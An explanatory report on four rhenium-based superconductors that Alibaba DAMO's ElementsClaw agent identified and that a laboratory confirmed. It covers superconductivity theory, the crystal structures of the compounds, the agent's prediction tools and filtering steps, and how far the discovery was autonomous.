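# The four superconducting compounds found with Alibaba's ElementsClaw and their laboratory confirmation

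## What did Alibaba announce, and what makes a material a superconductor?

On 3 July 2026 DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, announced that an AI agent named ElementsClaw had found four new superconductors and that laboratory tests had confirmed them. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough. The four are metallic compounds of rhenium, a rare heavy metal, with zirconium, hafnium, scandium or vanadium. One of them superconducts below 6.5 kelvin (K), or about −267 °C, the highest threshold of the four. DAMO developed the agent with Renmin University of China and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

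An agent in this sense is a program in which language models plan a task, call other software to carry out the steps and read the results. Here the other software predicts the properties of crystals, using a model with one billion parameters that the team trained on 125 million molecular and crystal structures. Chang's *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (2026) reports that the system went through 2.4 million stable crystal structures in 28 hours of graphics-processor time. It identified 68,000 possible superconductors, a figure that 第一财经's *阿里达摩院：AI智能体发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (2026) took from DAMO's own account on the messaging service WeChat. The 68,000 are predictions, and the laboratory has made only a handful of compounds.

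The headline of 凤凰网科技's *阿里达摩院：AI自主发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (2026), a Chinese report from the day of the July announcement, describes the AI as discovering the materials "autonomously". That is accurate for parts of the search, but people made and measured the samples and checked by hand what the agent had extracted from the literature. Chang repeated DAMO's description of the compounds as previously unknown. According to 钛媒体's short notice, *达摩院AI自主发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证*, however, Hf21Re25 had been overlooked in an existing database, and Zr4VRe7 came from a database entry with the wrong structure. The agent designed only the other two, generating HfZrRe4 from scratch and deriving Zr3ScRe8 by analogy with similar structures.

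Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) had posted the work on the preprint server arXiv on 26 April, well before July, as *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Materials Discovery*. The nineteen authors include the people who built the models and those who made the samples. They posted a second version on 29 April and have revised the paper again since. The April abstract gave critical temperatures of 6.8 K for Zr3ScRe8 and 6.7 K for HfZrRe4. The revised abstract gives 6.5 K and 5.9 K respectively, and DAMO quoted 6.5 K in July.

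The April and later figures differ mostly because they were measured differently. The April figures are the temperatures at which electrical resistance starts to fall as the sample cools. The later ones come from magnetic measurements, which respond at a slightly lower temperature. Neither choice is wrong, but the magnetic figure is more cautious because of what counts as proof of superconductivity.

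The team also presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. The abstract for that talk, *ElementsClaw* (2026), names the same four compounds and gives no temperatures. Alibaba ran its own workshop at the conference on 6 July, three days after the announcement. Rong, Xu and Zhao, in *AI for Science*, listed superconducting materials for it alongside virtual cells and drug discovery. The July coverage names no journal, and 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, a China Science Daily article dated 18 July, still gave the preprint as the place of publication.

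### What superconductivity is

In an ordinary metal, the electrons that carry a current scatter off impurities and vibrating atoms and lose energy as heat. In a superconductor, this loss stops below a critical temperature, or Tc, so a current in a closed superconducting ring can flow for years without a battery. Solid mercury, the first superconductor discovered, has a Tc of 4.2 K, according to Physics World.

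Besides having zero resistance, a superconductor must expel magnetic fields, an effect that Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld discovered in 1933. If a perfect conductor cooled in a magnetic field, it would trap the field inside, whereas a superconductor expels the field as it cools through Tc, except in a thin layer at the surface. Superconductivity is therefore a distinct state of matter, which a material enters through a sharp transition, as water does when it freezes.

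John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained in 1957 how this state arises in simple metals. Electrons repel one another, but they sit in a lattice of positively charged ions. An electron passing through pulls the nearby ions slightly towards it. The ions are heavy and slow, so the distortion outlasts the electron's passage, and the extra positive charge there briefly attracts a second electron. Vibrations of the lattice thus bind electrons into pairs, which all settle into one shared quantum state. Disturbing the current would require breaking a pair, which takes a minimum amount of energy called the superconducting gap. The gap measures how much pairing lowers the electrons' energy, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences explains in an account of recent work on nickel oxides. Above Tc, heat breaks the pairs and the metal becomes ordinary again.

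Superconductors that work in this way are called conventional. For them there is a widely used formula, which William McMillan devised in 1968 and Philip Allen and Robert Dynes later modified:

$$T_c = \frac{\omega_{\log}}{1.2}\;e^{-x}, \qquad \text{where} \quad x = \frac{1.04 + 1.04\,\lambda}{\lambda - \mu^* - 0.62\,\mu^*\lambda}$$

Here ω_log is a typical frequency of the lattice vibrations, expressed as a temperature. The coupling constant λ measures how strongly electrons and vibrations affect each other. μ* represents the repulsion between electrons that pairing has to overcome. Researchers usually set it to a standard value near 0.1 instead of computing it.

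The exponential makes Tc very sensitive to λ and μ*. For a hypothetical metal with ω_log = 200 K and μ* = 0.1, the formula gives a Tc of 2.4 K at λ = 0.5, 4.6 K at λ = 0.6, and 7.0 K at λ = 0.7. This modest change in the coupling covers the whole range of Tc values for the four compounds Alibaba announced. Raising μ* from 0.10 to 0.13, well within the usual uncertainty, lowers the Tc at λ = 0.6 from 4.6 K to 3.2 K.

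### Why new superconductors are hard to predict

Chang attributed the difficulty to the lack of a complete theory, and 赵 likewise wrote that researchers had to rely on trial and error because the mechanism was unclear. The cuprates, a family of copper oxides known since 1986, superconduct at the highest temperatures under ordinary pressure, but their mechanism was still unsolved in 2023, according to Asia News Network's *New superconductor discovered by scientists in Guangzhou*. One of the scientists said that solving it would allow researchers to design more useful materials with the help of computing and AI.

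It is less true of metallic compounds like the four here. ElementsClaw's tools are built around the conventional mechanism. The model that predicts Tc was also trained to predict λ and ω_log, and the team warns that its training data are poorly suited to cuprates and iron-based superconductors. The theory exists for conventional materials, and the obstacles are more practical.

One is the time the calculation takes. To use the formula, a physicist has to compute the crystal's vibrations and their coupling to the electrons from quantum mechanics. The team says the standard calculations for a single compound of zirconium, vanadium and rhenium take about two days. At that rate, calculating 2.4 million crystals one after another would take some 13,000 years. A trained model gives a rough answer in seconds, so a search like Alibaba's aims to reserve the slow calculations and the laboratory's time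 for the most promising crystals.

A second obstacle is that chemists may not be able to make the compound a formula describes. Many would instead separate into a mixture of simpler compounds. Even a compound that forms may contain defects, stray phases or magnetic atoms. Magnetic atoms tend to break electron pairs, and the usual calculations can miss them. A good prediction of Tc therefore describes only how the crystal would behave if it existed in the assumed form.

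Past experiments could in principle fill the gaps in the theory, but the record is patchy. The standard collection is SuperCon, a database that Japan's National Institute for Materials Science built from published measurements. Chang and 赵 both give its size as about 2,000 superconducting materials. The team's paper gives that figure for *ordered* crystals, in which each position belongs to one definite element. SuperCon has many more records, since chemists often tune a superconductor by replacing some of its atoms with other elements, and each mixture can have its own entry.

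The team also complains of duplicate entries, wrong labels and, above all, missing crystal structures. Structure matters because one formula can crystallize in several forms, and one form may superconduct while another does not. A newer dataset, SuperCon3D, adds three-dimensional structures to SuperCon's records, but it is also incomplete. ElementsClaw's literature search found 66 superconductors with known structures that were missing from SuperCon3D.

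The 68,000 candidates in the announcement are guesses of varying quality about crystals that mostly haven't been tested for superconductivity, and some may be impossible to make. The 2,000 known materials in SuperCon, by comparison, are there because someone measured them. The team writes of expanding the known superconducting space by orders of magnitude, but the candidates don't yet make the number of known superconductors more than thirty times larger.

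### What a laboratory has to show

To confirm that a candidate is a superconductor, the experimenter first has to know what is in the sample. Melting metals together in the right proportions does not guarantee the intended compound, and a small amount of some other phase can superconduct on its own. The usual check is powder X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms and produce a pattern of peaks that depends on the crystal structure. The experimenter then fits a structural model to the whole pattern, a procedure called Rietveld refinement, and looks for peaks that the model does not explain. Those peaks point to impurities, although traces of a few percent or less can go undetected.

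Researchers next measure the sample's resistance with four probes. Two contacts send a current through the sample and two others measure the voltage, which keeps the contacts' own resistance out of the result. As a superconductor cools, its resistance should fall sharply to zero, or at least below what the instrument can detect. Because the drop spans a range of temperatures, careful reports give both the temperature where it begins and the temperature where resistance reaches zero. A partial drop is weak evidence, since other changes in a material can also lower its resistance.

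A sample can show zero resistance even if most of it is ordinary metal, because one continuous superconducting path between the contacts is enough to short-circuit the rest. This is also why resistance measurements tend to give a higher Tc than magnetic ones. As the sample cools, the first connected path forms before most of the material becomes superconducting.

A magnetic measurement helps to close the loophole. The experimenter applies a small field and records the magnetic susceptibility, often written as 4πχ. A value of 0 means no response, and −1 means that the sample keeps the field out completely. If the experimenter cools the sample before applying the field, the result gives the shielding fraction, the share of the volume that superconducting currents screen. A high fraction is good evidence of bulk superconductivity, or superconductivity in most of the sample, but it isn't quite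 conclusive because a superconducting shell can screen a non-superconducting core. Cooling the sample with the field already on tests expulsion directly, though defects often trap some of the field and make the response look too small. Many physicists therefore also want to see the heat capacity, which jumps at Tc in proportion to the amount of material that becomes superconducting.

Reports on other new superconductors follow the same pattern. When a group under the physicist Xue Qikun announced that a nickel oxide superconducts at ordinary pressure with an onset temperature above 40 K, Shenzhen Government Online cited both zero resistance and the expulsion of magnetic fields as the evidence. Ukranews' *Chinese scientists discover new high-temperature superconductor*, about a different material from Zhao Jun's group at Fudan University, used a superconducting volume fraction of 86 percent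 as its headline figure rather than a temperature.

One compound the ElementsClaw team made, Zr2VRe3, showed a magnetic transition at about 8.5 K, higher than any of the four in the announcement. But its shielding fraction was at most about 1 percent, so the team attributed the signal to a trace impurity and left the compound off its list of superconductors.

For the four that did make the list, these are the critical temperatures in the revised paper, all of them from magnetic measurements:

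| Compound | Reported critical temperature |
|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | 5.9 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | 3.5 K |
| Hf21Re25 | 2.5 K |

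## Which four compounds are they, and what family do they belong to?

All four are intermetallic compounds, which consist of metals whose atoms sit in a regular crystal structure. Rhenium is the main ingredient in each, making up 54 to 67 percent of the atoms and 55 to 82 percent of the mass.

Three of the formulas are versions of AB2, in which A is a large atom and B a smaller one. In Zr3ScRe8, scandium replaces some of the zirconium, so there are four large atoms to eight of rhenium. Dividing by four gives (Zr0.75Sc0.25)Re2, where the brackets hold elements that share one kind of site. HfZrRe4 has one hafnium and one zirconium atom to four of rhenium, which gives (Hf0.5Zr0.5)Re2. Zr4VRe7 fits this pattern only if vanadium is counted with rhenium. There are then four zirconium atoms to eight others, which gives Zr(V0.125Re0.875)2.

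Hf21Re25 doesn't reduce in this way. It has only two elements, with about 1.19 rhenium atoms for each hafnium atom instead of 2.

### The Laves structure

Metals that combine in the ratio AB2 often form a Laves phase, one of a family of structures named after the German crystallographer Fritz Laves. Each large atom has 16 neighbours and each small one has 12, and the geometry is ideal when the large atom's radius is about 1.22 times the small one's. Zirconium and rhenium come close, with radii of roughly 1.60 and 1.37 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Hafnium and scandium atoms are about as large as zirconium's, while vanadium's are about as small as rhenium's. Based on size, hafnium and scandium should therefore share the large sites with zirconium, and vanadium should share the small sites with rhenium, which agrees with the arithmetic.

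*Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* (Ren, Chen and Jin, 2024) reports that thousands of materials are Laves phases and that nearly all of them have one of three structures. These are C14, C15 and C36, whose model compounds are MgZn2, MgCu2 and MgNi2, respectively. All three structures contain the same layers, stacked in different orders. ZrRe2 and HfRe2, the two simple compounds on which the Alibaba team's mixtures are based, both have the C14 structure.

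The database entry *Crystal Structure of Re2Zr* takes the structure of ZrRe2 from a 1942 paper in *Naturwissenschaften*. In *Time-Reversal Symmetry Breaking in Re-Based Kagome Lattice Superconductor*, Mandal, Kataria and colleagues (2024) refined the structure again from powder X-ray diffraction and got cell dimensions within about half a percent of the earlier ones.

The crystal's repeating block, or unit cell, is 5.27 Å wide and 8.64 Å high and holds four zirconium atoms and eight rhenium atoms. Six of the rhenium atoms lie in two flat layers, one a quarter and the other three quarters of the way up the cell. In each layer they form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners and leave hexagonal holes between them. The other two rhenium atoms sit between the layers, above and below triangles, and the zirconium atoms sit above and below the hexagons.

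The triangles alternate between larger and smaller, a pattern physicists call a "breathing" kagome lattice. Mandal and colleagues measured distances of 2.58 and 2.69 Å between neighbouring rhenium atoms in a layer, a difference of about 4 percent.

The twelve-atom cell also accounts for the awkward formulas. With four large sites and eight small ones, the smallest possible change to an ordered cell is one atom in four or one in eight:

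| Compound | The four large sites | The eight small sites |
|---|---|---|
| ZrRe2 | 4 Zr | 8 Re |
| Zr3ScRe8 | 3 Zr, 1 Sc | 8 Re |
| HfZrRe4 | 2 Hf, 2 Zr | 8 Re |
| Zr4VRe7 | 4 Zr | 7 Re, 1 V |

For mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, Li and colleagues had the agent generate crystals by dividing twelve atoms among the elements in every possible way. Of the 55 combinations that include all three elements, only three have eight rhenium atoms, which gives the Laves ratio of two rhenium atoms to each atom of hafnium or zirconium. The agent put forward exactly those three, HfZr3Re8, HfZrRe4 and Hf3ZrRe8, for the laboratory.

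### What the kagome layers do

Every C14 Laves phase, including MgZn2 itself, has kagome layers, so they do not make the new compounds exotic. The review *Kagome metals* (2025) covers Laves phases alongside more famous kagome materials. Whether a compound is labelled a Laves phase or a kagome metal is partly a matter of emphasis. The preprint on ZrRe2 by Ren, Chen and Jin has "Laves compound" in its title, but the journal version's title, as cited in *Multiband superconductivity in the kagome-lattice superconductor Re2Zr* (2026), has "breathing Kagome metal" instead.

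Physicists are interested in the kagome pattern because it can trap electrons. In an ideal kagome lattice, the waves by which an electron would leave a hexagon can cancel one another. Many of the resulting trapped states share the same energy, and together they form a flat band. If that energy is close to that of the electrons that carry current, many more electrons can pair, and superconductivity may become stronger or take an unusual form.

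This probably does not happen in ZrRe2. Ren, Chen and Jin calculated its electronic structure and ruled out a flat band as the cause of its superconductivity, which they found to be weakly coupled. Mandal and colleagues implanted muons, short-lived particles that act as tiny magnetic probes, and saw signs that weak magnetic fields may arise inside the material when it superconducts. Conventional theory does not predict such fields. But they describe the effect only as possible, and the jump in heat capacity they measured was close to the conventional value.

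Li and colleagues write that in earlier experiments, superconductivity weakened or vanished when other elements replaced rhenium in the kagome layers, while replacing zirconium did little harm. Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4 keep all their rhenium. In Zr4VRe7, vanadium replaces one rhenium atom in eight, and this compound has the lowest critical temperature of the three Laves-type compounds.

The vanadium atom in Zr4VRe7 could go either into a kagome layer or between the layers. *Kagome metals* describes ordered Laves phases of three elements in which the third element sits between the layers. Zr2VRe3, which the team made and found not to superconduct in bulk, has the right ratio for this order, with two vanadium atoms to go between the layers for every six rhenium atoms in them. Zr4VRe7 is halfway between ZrRe2 and Zr2VRe3 in composition.

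This may also explain the database error that the agent corrected. GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals, lists Zr4VRe7 as orthorhombic, meaning its cell has the symmetry of a brick. ElementsClaw predicted a hexagonal structure with lower energy. The twelve-atom cell would be orthorhombic if its single vanadium atom sat in one of the kagome layers, but would keep its threefold symmetry and hexagonal shape if the atom sat between them. The correction could therefore be a move of one atom within the same framework.

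Diffraction confirmed that the sample is hexagonal, but this does not by itself establish the predicted arrangement, because vanadium distributed at random over all the rhenium sites would also look hexagonal on average. Such disorder is quite likely in a sample that has solidified from a melt.

### A conflict over the symmetry

A crystal's space group is the full set of movements that leave it looking the same. Li and colleagues give Zr4VRe7 and Zr3ScRe8 the space group P6/mmm, which they call characteristic of the parent phase. But Mandal and colleagues found that ZrRe2 has the space group P6₃/mmc, as in the 1942 structure, and they note that HfRe2 has the same structure as ZrRe2.

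The 6 in P6/mmm means that turning the crystal 60 degrees about an axis leaves it unchanged. The small 3 in 6₃ marks a screw axis, which means the crystal must also be shifted along the axis by half the height of the cell to look the same after the turn.

A kagome layer looks the same after a 60-degree turn only if the turn is about the center of a hexagon. A crystal with kagome layers and P6/mmm symmetry must therefore have its hexagons stacked directly above one another. *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2 and Predictions of New Kagome Flat Band* (2025) gives P6/mmm as the space group of LaRu3Si2, which belongs to a separate family of kagome compounds with the ratio 1:3:2. In a C14 Laves phase, each hexagon lies above a triangle of the layer below, so the crystal cannot have a pure sixfold rotation axis.

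Replacing some of the atoms also cannot turn P6₃/mmc into P6/mmm. Putting scandium on one particular zirconium site in every cell removes symmetries without adding any. If scandium spreads over the zirconium sites at random, the average symmetry remains P6₃/mmc. Crystals with P6/mmm symmetry would not be Laves phases of the ZrRe₂ type.

The most likely explanation is a labelling error. The symbol for the rotations and reflections in P6₃/mmc, ignoring any shifts in position, is 6/mmm, which is easy to mistake for P6/mmm. The team also knew the parent compound well, since Shifeng Jin, who supervised the laboratory work, had described ZrRe2 as C14 with two co-authors. The diffraction data could show which label is correct, because P6₃/mmc forbids certain peaks that P6/mmm allows, including those indexed as 001 and 003.

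If the P6/mmm label is a mistake, the three compounds are ordinary C14 Laves phases and their formulas are still correct. The mistake would still matter to anyone repeating the search, because Li and colleagues list P6/mmm among the conditions that led the agent to Zr3ScRe8. A strict filter for that space group would exclude every ordered variant of the ZrRe2 structure.

### Hf21Re25, a relative of the Laves phases

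The structure of Hf21Re25 is known through its zirconium counterpart, Zr21Re25, which Cenzual, Parthé and Waterstrat reported in 1986 as a new structure type. The crystal is rhombohedral, meaning its basic cell is a cube stretched or squashed along one diagonal. Unbroken columns with the MgZn2 structure, about 12 Å thick, run through it. *Zr21Re25 Structure* (Hicks, Mehl and colleagues, 2021), an entry in a library of crystal structure types, lists Hf21Re25 among the compounds with this structure.

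The 21 and 25 in the formula come from the structure's smallest repeating unit, which has 92 atoms. In the zirconium compound, 50 of these are rhenium, on six kinds of site, and 42 are zirconium, on four other kinds. Halving both numbers gives 25 and 21. The ideal structure has a fixed ratio, just as ZrRe2 has a fixed ratio of 1 to 2, although Li and colleagues call Hf21Re25 "non-stoichiometric", a term for compounds whose composition departs from a fixed ratio.

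The crystal's dimensions fit Laves columns. *Structure 2020031*, the Crystallography Open Database entry for the 1986 work, uses a larger hexagonal cell, 25.85 Å across and 8.77 Å high. The height is within 2 percent of the ZrRe2 cell's, as expected if the Laves pattern continues in that direction. Sideways, the pattern extends for a little over two ZrRe2 cells before the arrangement changes. Rhenium makes up 54 percent of the atoms in the whole crystal but 67 percent in a Laves phase, so the regions between the columns must be richer in zirconium, or in hafnium for Hf21Re25.

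Magnesium and zinc form a matching pair of compounds. MgZn2 is the model for C14, and *The intermetallic compound Mg21Zn25* (Cerny and Renaudin, 2002) reports that a more magnesium-rich compound has the Zr21Re25 structure. The paper adds that this compound deviates slightly from the rules for Frank–Kasper phases, the wider class of densely packed structures that includes the Laves phases. Hf21Re25 is thus closely related to the Laves phases but is not one of them.

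This relationship also complicates the laboratory work. When the team melted hafnium and rhenium together in a 21 to 25 ratio, HfRe2, which is also a superconductor, formed alongside the intended compound.

### Why four and not six

The supplement to the team's paper presents six "newly discovered superconducting compounds", two more than the abstract and the July announcement report. The extra two are HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8, which differ from HfZrRe4 only in the ratio of hafnium to zirconium.

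The announcement may have named four compounds partly for presentation, because the list in 钛媒体's notice has one for each of the four ways of finding a candidate. HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 came from the same generative search as HfZrRe4, so including them would not have added a fifth way.

The three compounds can also be grouped together on chemical grounds, because they are probably compositions of a single solid solution, a crystal in which two elements share the same kind of site at random and in variable proportion. The general formula would be (HfₓZr₁₋ₓ)Re2, with x equal to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the three samples. The compounds at the two ends of the series, ZrRe2 and HfRe2, were already known to superconduct. Hafnium and zirconium atoms are nearly the same size and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so they are unlikely to separate into different sites. All three ratios gave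 nearly pure samples, and their critical temperatures lie within 0.2 K of one another.

In a solid solution, the ratios in between should form as well, so the number of "compounds" depends on how many samples researchers make. Counting the combinations of elements is more informative, and there are four: hafnium–zirconium–rhenium, zirconium–scandium–rhenium, zirconium–vanadium–rhenium and hafnium–rhenium. This count agrees with the announcement but not with every part of the paper. One of the paper's figures, which covers only mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, also marks four novel superconductors, but they are Hf21Re25 and the three hafnium–zirconium compositions.

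The count could have been higher, because the agent's candidates also included ZrScRe4 and ZrSc3Re8. These differ from Zr3ScRe8 in their ratio of zirconium to scandium, just as the three hafnium–zirconium compounds differ in their ratio of hafnium to zirconium. Of the three scandium compounds, the team chose to make only Zr3ScRe8, for which the agent had predicted the highest critical temperature.

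## How did the agent and its users arrive at these compounds?

The critical temperature predicted for Zr3ScRe8 came from one of four tools that the team built on Elements, its one-billion-parameter model of atomic structures. Elements learned in two ways. For stable structures, the team shifted the atoms at random and trained the model to work out the shifts. For unstable ones, it trained the model to predict the energy and the forces on the atoms. The team then retrained copies of the model on smaller, specialised datasets, and each copy became a tool with one job:

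| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Condition for a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements-T | Crystal structure | Critical temperature | Above 4 K |
| Elements-C | Crystal structure | Probability of being a superconductor | Above 0.5 |
| Elements-E | Crystal structure | Formation energy, which gives the energy above hull | Below 0 and below 0.05 eV per atom, respectively |
| Elements-G | Chemical formula | Crystal structure | None |

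Li and colleagues trained Elements-T on calculated values from existing databases, which gave critical temperatures for 1,227 materials, and coupling constants and vibration frequencies for 8,241 structures. The tool therefore estimates what the slow quantum-mechanical calculation would give, including any errors. The team trained Elements-C on experimental results from published papers that report materials as superconducting or not. It had to collect these results first, so Elements-C did not exist when the search began.

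Elements-E estimates whether a crystal could exist. The formation energy compares a compound with its pure elements, and a negative value means that the elements give off energy when they combine. But a compound that is more stable than its elements can still split into other compounds. The energy above hull accounts for this by measuring how far the compound's energy lies above that of the most stable mixture of phases with the same composition. The team accepts values up to 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom, because crystals slightly above the hull often form anyway and the predicted energies have errors. If a competing phase is missing from the comparison, the compound looks more stable than it is.

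Elements-G starts from a random cell with randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step until a plausible crystal remains. It was trained on about 45,000 stable crystals with at most 20 atoms in the unit cell. Elements-G takes about five minutes to generate a structure for Zr2VRe3, while the other three tools together assess it in under two seconds.

The agent uses language models to turn a user's typed request into a series of calls to these tools. The team built it on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. Language models also read the scientific literature. For each material, OpenAI's GPT-5 receives the crystal structure and a paper, and has to determine whether anyone has measured superconductivity in exactly that structure.

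The written instructions for this task list typical mistakes, such as treating the mention of a magnetometer as a report of a superconductor, or mistaking a critical temperature quoted for comparison for that of the material in question. Other mistakes are counting a theoretical prediction as proof or the absence of a test as a negative result. A second set of instructions then covers combining the findings from all the papers on a material into one verdict, with notes on its toxicity and how hard it is to make.

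### Separating known materials from untested ones

The first search began with about 72,000 structures from two collections. One was the Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS), a database of crystals that experimenters have reported. The other was a set of compounds with kagome lattices from *Database of superconductors with kagome lattice by high-throughput screening* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

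Elements-T predicted a critical temperature above 4 K for 1,524 of these structures, about 2 percent. The literature search found that 158 were known superconductors, 385 were known non-superconductors, and 981 had apparently never been tested for superconductivity. Only 29 percent of the 543 tested materials were superconductors. A predicted temperature above 4 K was therefore weak evidence by itself, so the team wanted a second tool trained on experimental results.

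The team ran the extraction three times with the model GPT-5.4. Each run found between 143 and 145 of the 158 superconductors, and the pooled results included 154. Another language model, Opus-4.6, reviewed the materials that GPT-5.4 had left as untested, and people checked every reported superconductor by hand.

GPT-5.4 missed three of the remaining four because it failed to match two descriptions of the same crystal structure. In each case, the database used the smallest repeating cell and the paper used a larger, conventional cell. The model missed the fourth even though a table in a book listed it.

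The other two groups are less certain. The instructions allowed the model to rule out typical insulators, such as aluminium oxide, on chemical grounds alone, so the 385 negatives may include materials that nobody has tested. Some of the 981 "untested" materials may have results that the search missed. The team acknowledges that language models can overlook preprints and papers in languages other than English.

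"Untested" also has a narrow meaning here. Under the instructions, a material does not count as a known superconductor if its published structure differs from the one in the database, even when the formula is the same. So the formulas NbRu, TaRu, TaBRu and BW appear in both the team's list of known superconductors and its later list of candidates.

The 66 superconductors missing from SuperCon3D were among these 158. All were already known, and some, such as Nb3Al, with a critical temperature of 18.5 K, and V3Ga, with 15 K, have been familiar to specialists for decades. The 66 entries cover 62 formulas, since molybdenum nitride appears in three crystal forms and two other compounds appear in two each. A few, such as the barium hydride BaH12, superconduct only under very high pressure. Finding the 66 showed that the agent could collect scattered measurements and match them to structures, and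 those measurements became training data.

At the users' instruction, the agent next trained Elements-C on the 158 positive and 385 negative examples. Papers often report slightly different dimensions for the same crystal, and the team kept all the versions, which expanded the set to 1,138 positive and 2,026 negative structures. The team put all versions of a crystal either in the training data or in the data for checking the tool, so that Elements-C could not score well by recognising near-copies of crystals it had trained on.

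### The dialogue that led to rhenium

Li and colleagues published the next stage as a dialogue in which a user made five requests. The user first asked the agent to run Elements-C on the 981 untested materials, and Elements-C classified 314 of them as likely superconductors.

In their second request, the users asked the agent to map the results and suggest promising three-element systems. The agent described each material by its chemical composition and used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. One corner of the map held many likely superconductors, and the agent counted the elements there. Zirconium occurred in 37 materials, boron in 36, silicon in 32 and rhenium in 27. The agent recommended a closer look at compounds containing zirconium.

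The user accepted zirconium and asked which other element gave the highest average score in combination with it. Rhenium came first with 4.18 on the tool's internal scale (a probability of 98.5 percent), followed by sulphur with 4.10 (98.4 percent). Rhenium's average covers only two compounds, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25, and sulphur's score comes from one, so the statistical support for choosing rhenium over the alternatives is very weak.

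In the fourth request the user listed a series of filters. The fifth narrowed the remaining materials to those with zirconium or rhenium and asked for the three with the highest confidence. The whole search, from the original collections to the recommendations, went as follows:

| Step | Materials left |
|---|---|
| Structures in the two collections | About 72,000 |
| Elements-T predicts a critical temperature above 4 K | 1,524 |
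| The literature search finds no test of superconductivity | 981 |
| Elements-C classifies the material as a superconductor | 314 |
| Remove known superconductors and non-superconductors | 273 |
| Remove duplicates of Elements-C's training examples | 246 |
| Remove radioactive and toxic elements | 166 |
| Remove MPDS entries whose formulas do not match | 146 |
| Remove high-temperature and high-pressure phases | 139 |
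| Remove purely theoretical and hard-to-make structures | 139 |
| Check existence and stability in the Materials Project database | 53 |
| Keep materials with zirconium or rhenium | 14 |
| Take the highest Elements-C scores | 3 |

The literature search had labelled all 314 as untested, but the filter for known materials removed 41 of them. The search had evidently left some known materials in the untested group, perhaps as separate database entries.

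The largest cut after that, 86 materials, came from checks against the Materials Project, a public database of mostly calculated crystal properties. The user required that the database list crystals from MPDS as experimentally observed, but accepted calculated stability for those from the kagome collection.

The filter for hard-to-make structures removed nothing. It tests only whether the published synthesis needs more heat or pressure than ordinary laboratory equipment can provide, and a synthesis can be difficult in other ways. Zr21Re25 passed the filter and became one of the three recommendations, but the team decided not to pursue it because earlier work had documented problems in making it.

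The three recommendations were Hf21Re25 and Zr2VRe3, each with a probability of 98.6 percent, and Zr21Re25, with 98.4 percent. Hf21Re25 contains no zirconium but remained eligible because the user had asked for zirconium *or* rhenium. Only two of the 14 materials contain both elements.

The restriction to these elements did not affect the result, because the same three compounds have the highest scores among all 53. The choice of ranking mattered much more, because if the user had asked for the highest predicted critical temperature, Hf21Re25 would have come fifth among the 14 and seventeenth among the 53, and the team might never have synthesized it.

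The rest of the list suggests why an expert would not simply accept the tools' predictions. Five of the 14 materials combine rhenium with thulium, neodymium, dysprosium, terbium or holmium, rare earths whose atoms are usually magnetic and are therefore likely to break electron pairs. Elements-C still gave four of the five a probability above 90 percent.

### Four routes to four compounds

The abstract of *ElementsClaw* labels each compound by how it was found. Hf21Re25 is "database-latent" because its structure was already in MPDS, and the search just described picked it out. The other two recommendations did not lead directly to new superconductors, since the team set Zr21Re25 aside and Zr2VRe3 failed in the laboratory. They still helped guide the later searches, which concentrated on zirconium and rhenium combined with hafnium or vanadium.

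HfZrRe4 is the "de novo generated" compound. The agent surveyed existing data on hafnium, zirconium and rhenium and found four known superconductors, each containing rhenium and one of the other two metals. Elements-G then produced a crystal structure for each twelve-atom mixture of these metals, which extended the search beyond the existing data. Elements-E removed the unstable structures, and Elements-T and Elements-C tested the rest for superconductivity.

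The team also combined the predictions into a single score. Critical temperature counts for half of the score, and formation energy and energy above hull count for a quarter each, with lower energies scoring better. The team mapped this score across all the mixtures to see which regions looked promising. As a control, the laboratory also tried to make HfZrRe, which the tools had filtered out because its predicted energy above hull was more than 0.1 eV per atom.

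"De novo" describes how the agent obtained the crystal structure and doesn't mean that the chemistry was unexpected. A chemist who knew that ZrRe2 and HfRe2 both superconduct could have proposed mixing them without a generative model. The search added a comparison with the other mixtures on the grid, which gave the team a reason to make these and not the others. The grid only includes compositions that fit into twelve atoms, so it could not have produced Hf21Re25, whose repeating unit is much larger.

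Zr4VRe7, the "structurally reinterpreted" compound, came from the search among mixtures of zirconium, vanadium and rhenium. When making it, the team targeted ElementsClaw's hexagonal structure instead of the orthorhombic one in GNoME.

The agent can make this kind of correction because Elements-G builds a structure for the formula without using the one in the database, and Elements-E then estimates its energy. Elements' training data included half a million crystals from GNoME, probably including the orthorhombic version, so the correction is some evidence that the model did more than reproduce its training data.

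Zr3ScRe8 came from a second, much larger search, which produced the 68,000 candidates in the announcement. It covered 2.4 million crystals from Elements' own training data, which the team had assembled from GNoME and other databases of calculated structures. About 3 percent of the crystals qualified as likely superconductors. This search drew far less on the literature than the first, since nobody had checked each candidate for earlier measurements.

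The team had already found that hafnium could replace zirconium in ZrRe2 without destroying superconductivity. It asked the agent to look for similar replacements, rather than simply taking the crystals with the highest predicted temperatures from this list. The crystal had to keep the space group the researchers attributed to the parent compound and leave the rhenium kagome layers intact. The abstract calls the compound "motif-guided" because of the second condition, the motif being the rhenium framework.

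Five compounds met the conditions, all with predicted critical temperatures above 9 K: the three scandium compounds, plus LuZrRe4 and TmZrRe4, in which lutetium or thulium replaces half of the zirconium. People had used what they learned from the earlier samples to set the conditions that reduced 68,000 candidates to these five. Picking Zr3ScRe8 from the scandium compounds then took only a simple ranking.

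### How autonomous was the discovery?

The headline from 凤凰网科技 uses the word "autonomously", and the abstract of *ElementsClaw* likewise describes the system as "autonomously orchestrated". The full paper qualifies this in places, stating that the agent plans and carries out actions in response to users' instructions and that the whole process took place under human oversight.

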